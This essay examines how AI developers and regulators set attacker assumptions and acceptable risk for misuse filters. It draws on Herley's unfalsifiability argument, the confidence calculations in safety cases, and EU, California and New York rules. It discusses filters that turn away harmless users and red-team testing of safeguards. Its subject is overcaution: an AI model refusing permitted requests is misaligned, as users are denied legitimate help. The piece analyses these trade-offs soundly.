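Practitioners can agree on the chance that answering a request will cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to answer it. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is a million times as bad as withholding the answer should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in a million chance of causing it. Someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad should refuse only above about 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the first person would refuse and the second would answer.

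European policy allows for both worst-case and probabilistic assumptions about attackers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. It recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It doesn't specify how much biomedical research is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

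Developers can measure some of what practitioners dispute, such as how many harmless requests their filters block and whether the blocked users rephrase, go elsewhere or abandon the work. More accurate filters also make the dispute less important. After Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters, for example, people who disagreed about the value of the affected requests had much less to argue about.

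However, the ratio of H to B is a value judgement that somebody has to make. Governments already make similar judgements when they put a monetary value on preventing a death. If a regulator set the ratio for AI misuse, developers might still dislike the figure, but they would all use it instead of each using their own.

### What counts as evidence

Security engineers and risk analysts also disagree about what would prove them wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. The absence of attacks therefore can't refute a claim that a system is insecure unless the claim gives a deadline. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but someone who thinks such passwords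 are insecure can always reply that he has been lucky so far.

No observation can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary, because somebody would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore add precautions to the list, but even a long period without attacks can't justify removing one. The resulting advice can be absurd. Someone who followed the usual advice and memorised a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

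It might seem safer to claim only that a precaution improves security. But suppose people who take the precaution suffer just as many attacks as those who don't. Its defenders have several replies:

- It may be a second line of defence, like a ship's lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks.
- Attackers may currently have an easier way in.
- The attack may be too rare for a difference to show. If it affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

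The problem is hard because all of these replies may be true. But the claim isn't based on results if no result would count against it.

Ten years without an attack wouldn't refute the claim that, without a certain filter, a sufficiently motivated attacker will use an AI model to make a weapon. Herley says the phrase "sufficiently motivated attacker" is so elastic that nobody can show its conditions have been met. He also points out that an unnecessary precaution matters less when most of the waste comes at the start, as with the mathematical analysis of a key-exchange protocol. But an unnecessary AI filter would keep using computing power on every request and turning away some harmless users every day.

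Herley's argument doesn't apply to every worst-case claim. If a developer says that its filter is enough to stop novices who have 100 hours, a single novice who gets past it in 90 hours refutes the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends using counterexamples like this to improve security claims, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for scientific theories. Red-team tests can therefore be good science, as long as the developer and the testers set the attacker's limits beforehand.

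Risk analysts have a similar difficulty with events that have never happened. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. After ten years without an epidemic, an observer who had thought them equally likely to be right would favour the second by only 52 to 48. Rejecting the 1 per cent estimate at the usual 95 per cent standard would take about 300 years without an epidemic, and the true chance would have to stay constant throughout. If an epidemic happened in the first year, the observer would favour the first analyst by ten to one, but the second could still attribute it to chance.

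The absence of attacks can in principle be evidence that an estimated probability of attack is too high, but it accumulates far too slowly to help a developer that has to decide this year. Herley notes that critics fault risk analysts for lacking probabilities for many attacks, but replies that people who rely on untestable claims also end up judging which assumptions seem most plausible. Even specialists judge differently. In a survey he cites, 231 computer security experts differed greatly on how important various pieces of advice were for ordinary users.

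Herley's partial remedy is to state when a precaution should make a visible difference, so that finding none would count against it. Both sides could do this for AI by making predictions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, as forecasters did before the laboratory trial with novices. If they agree in advance how far each possible result should change their minds, they can at least narrow their factual disagreement without waiting for an attack.

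### Putting a number on confidence

One can combine these kinds of evidence by calculating how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, if a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95 per cent confident in the forecast.

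The difference between the risk an argument estimates and the chance that the argument is wrong matters a great deal for catastrophes. In a hypothetical example, a developer argues that the yearly risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. Reviewers are 95 per cent confident in the argument and think the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. The overall risk could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

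Barrett and colleagues worked through one small part of the case, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each of these three steps rests on evidence, and four further assumptions connect the evidence and the steps to the conclusion. That makes seven elements. Using made-up confidence levels for all seven, they combined them in two ways:

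product: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5, which they round up to 0

Multiplying the confidences in the seven elements gives the correct overall confidence only if the elements are independent. If their relationship is unknown, the overall confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The maximum is the confidence in the weakest element. The minimum is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1.

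To reach 95 per cent confidence overall by either method, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven elements, or about 99.93 per cent if there were 70. Experts can hardly justify such figures for judgements about future attackers. Barrett and colleagues think confidence in the completed case could easily fall to zero.

They conclude that the absolute numbers aren't trustworthy but that the calculation is useful for comparisons. In their example, resolving a doubt about whether monitoring would catch the attack raises confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Resolving a doubt about whether staff would switch the model off raises it only to 0.20, which is a reason to investigate the monitoring first.

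The score is low partly because of the method, in which every uncertain step lowers the total. A developer that spells out its assumptions therefore scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Two independent arguments, each with an 80 per cent chance of being sound, would give a 96 per cent chance that at least one was sound.

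New kinds of attack are harder to deal with. The developer can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it relies on monitoring. It then has to assess the risk that the monitoring will miss such attacks, which also requires knowing what those attacks are.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal. They recommend common guidelines for assessing confidence, and outside reviewers to look for flaws in the argument. These steps would show two readers which element they disagree about, which they may be able to test, but wouldn't produce a reliable percentage.

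### Who gains from which attacker

People's incentives can affect which assumptions seem reasonable to them. Suppose a company would earn $500 million from a model with light safeguards and $400 million from one with strong safeguards. The strong safeguards would prevent $300 million of expected harm, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. It would give up $100 million to save itself $30 million, although society as a whole would be $200 million better off. The company's staff can therefore be honest and still have a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates of attackers' skill.

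Security firms have the opposite incentive, because customers who fear strong attackers buy more protection. Researchers also find it easier to publish a successful attack than a failed one. If 20 teams test a filter and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking it, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If only successful teams publish, readers will probably hear that the filter was broken but not how many teams failed. A worst-case analyst doesn't need that number, but a risk analyst needs it to estimate how hard the filter is to break.

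A developer that already has expensive safeguards can also gain from emphasizing the threat from strong attackers, because rules that require those safeguards will hurt its smaller competitors more.

None of this shows whose assumptions are correct, but it is a reason to let someone with less at stake check them. Under the code of practice, companies agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate over what the evaluators publish. Companies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators from the developer, but they don't stop evaluators from wanting dramatic results. Publishing every test, including the failures and the hours spent, would help reduce that bias.

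The code also divides responsibility within each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating these roles would achieve little if the same executive owned the risk and provided the assurance.

### Who may set the assumption

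Laws could take the choice of attacker away from developers, but so far they mostly require developers to explain their choices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. This table compares it with the European code:

| | EU code of practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|
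| Likelihood | Company estimates it, in numbers or words | Risk must be "foreseeable and material", but no estimate is required |
| Severity | Company estimates it | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Acceptable risk | Company sets and justifies its own criteria, with a safety margin | Company describes its own thresholds; the law sets no maximum |
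| Attackers | Company names those its security against theft must stop | The law names no class of attacker |

The code is closer to the probabilistic approach, because companies have to estimate both probability and severity, though a score such as "moderate" is enough. Companies must also sort models into risk tiers based on what the models can do, and may include risk estimates in the tiers. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable.

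For model theft, the code requires a company to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is similar to the design basis threat for nuclear plants, except that the company writes it. The measure on safeguards against misuse has no matching requirement. It requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", without specifying how much pressure is sufficient. If a company tests its safeguards against novices, some readers may consider that sufficient while others expect tests against experts.

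California's law sets how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe but leaves the rest largely to developers. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, so its definition partly depends on uplift. It covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a model may therefore fall outside that part of the definition.

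New York's legislature went further in June 2025 with a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The ban would have given courts a say in how much risk is acceptable. That December, the governor and legislators agreed to drop it and bring the law close to California's, with a planned start in January 2027.

The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August.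 By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Officials may still struggle to compare companies' answers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on standard releases and have less consistently covered programmes for trusted users, who may face fewer safeguards.

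Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that wouldn't tell companies which to make. The code already partly does this by requiring companies that sign it to tell the AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to what Herley wanted from security claims, though the public may not see the companies' reasons.

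The AI Office could narrow the dispute further by asking companies to name the attackers their misuse safeguards must stop, as they already do for theft. It wouldn't need to know how many such attackers exist. It is harder to decide how much risk from everyone else is acceptable, and evidence alone can't settle that. If legislators don't decide, each developer will keep deciding for people who have no say.
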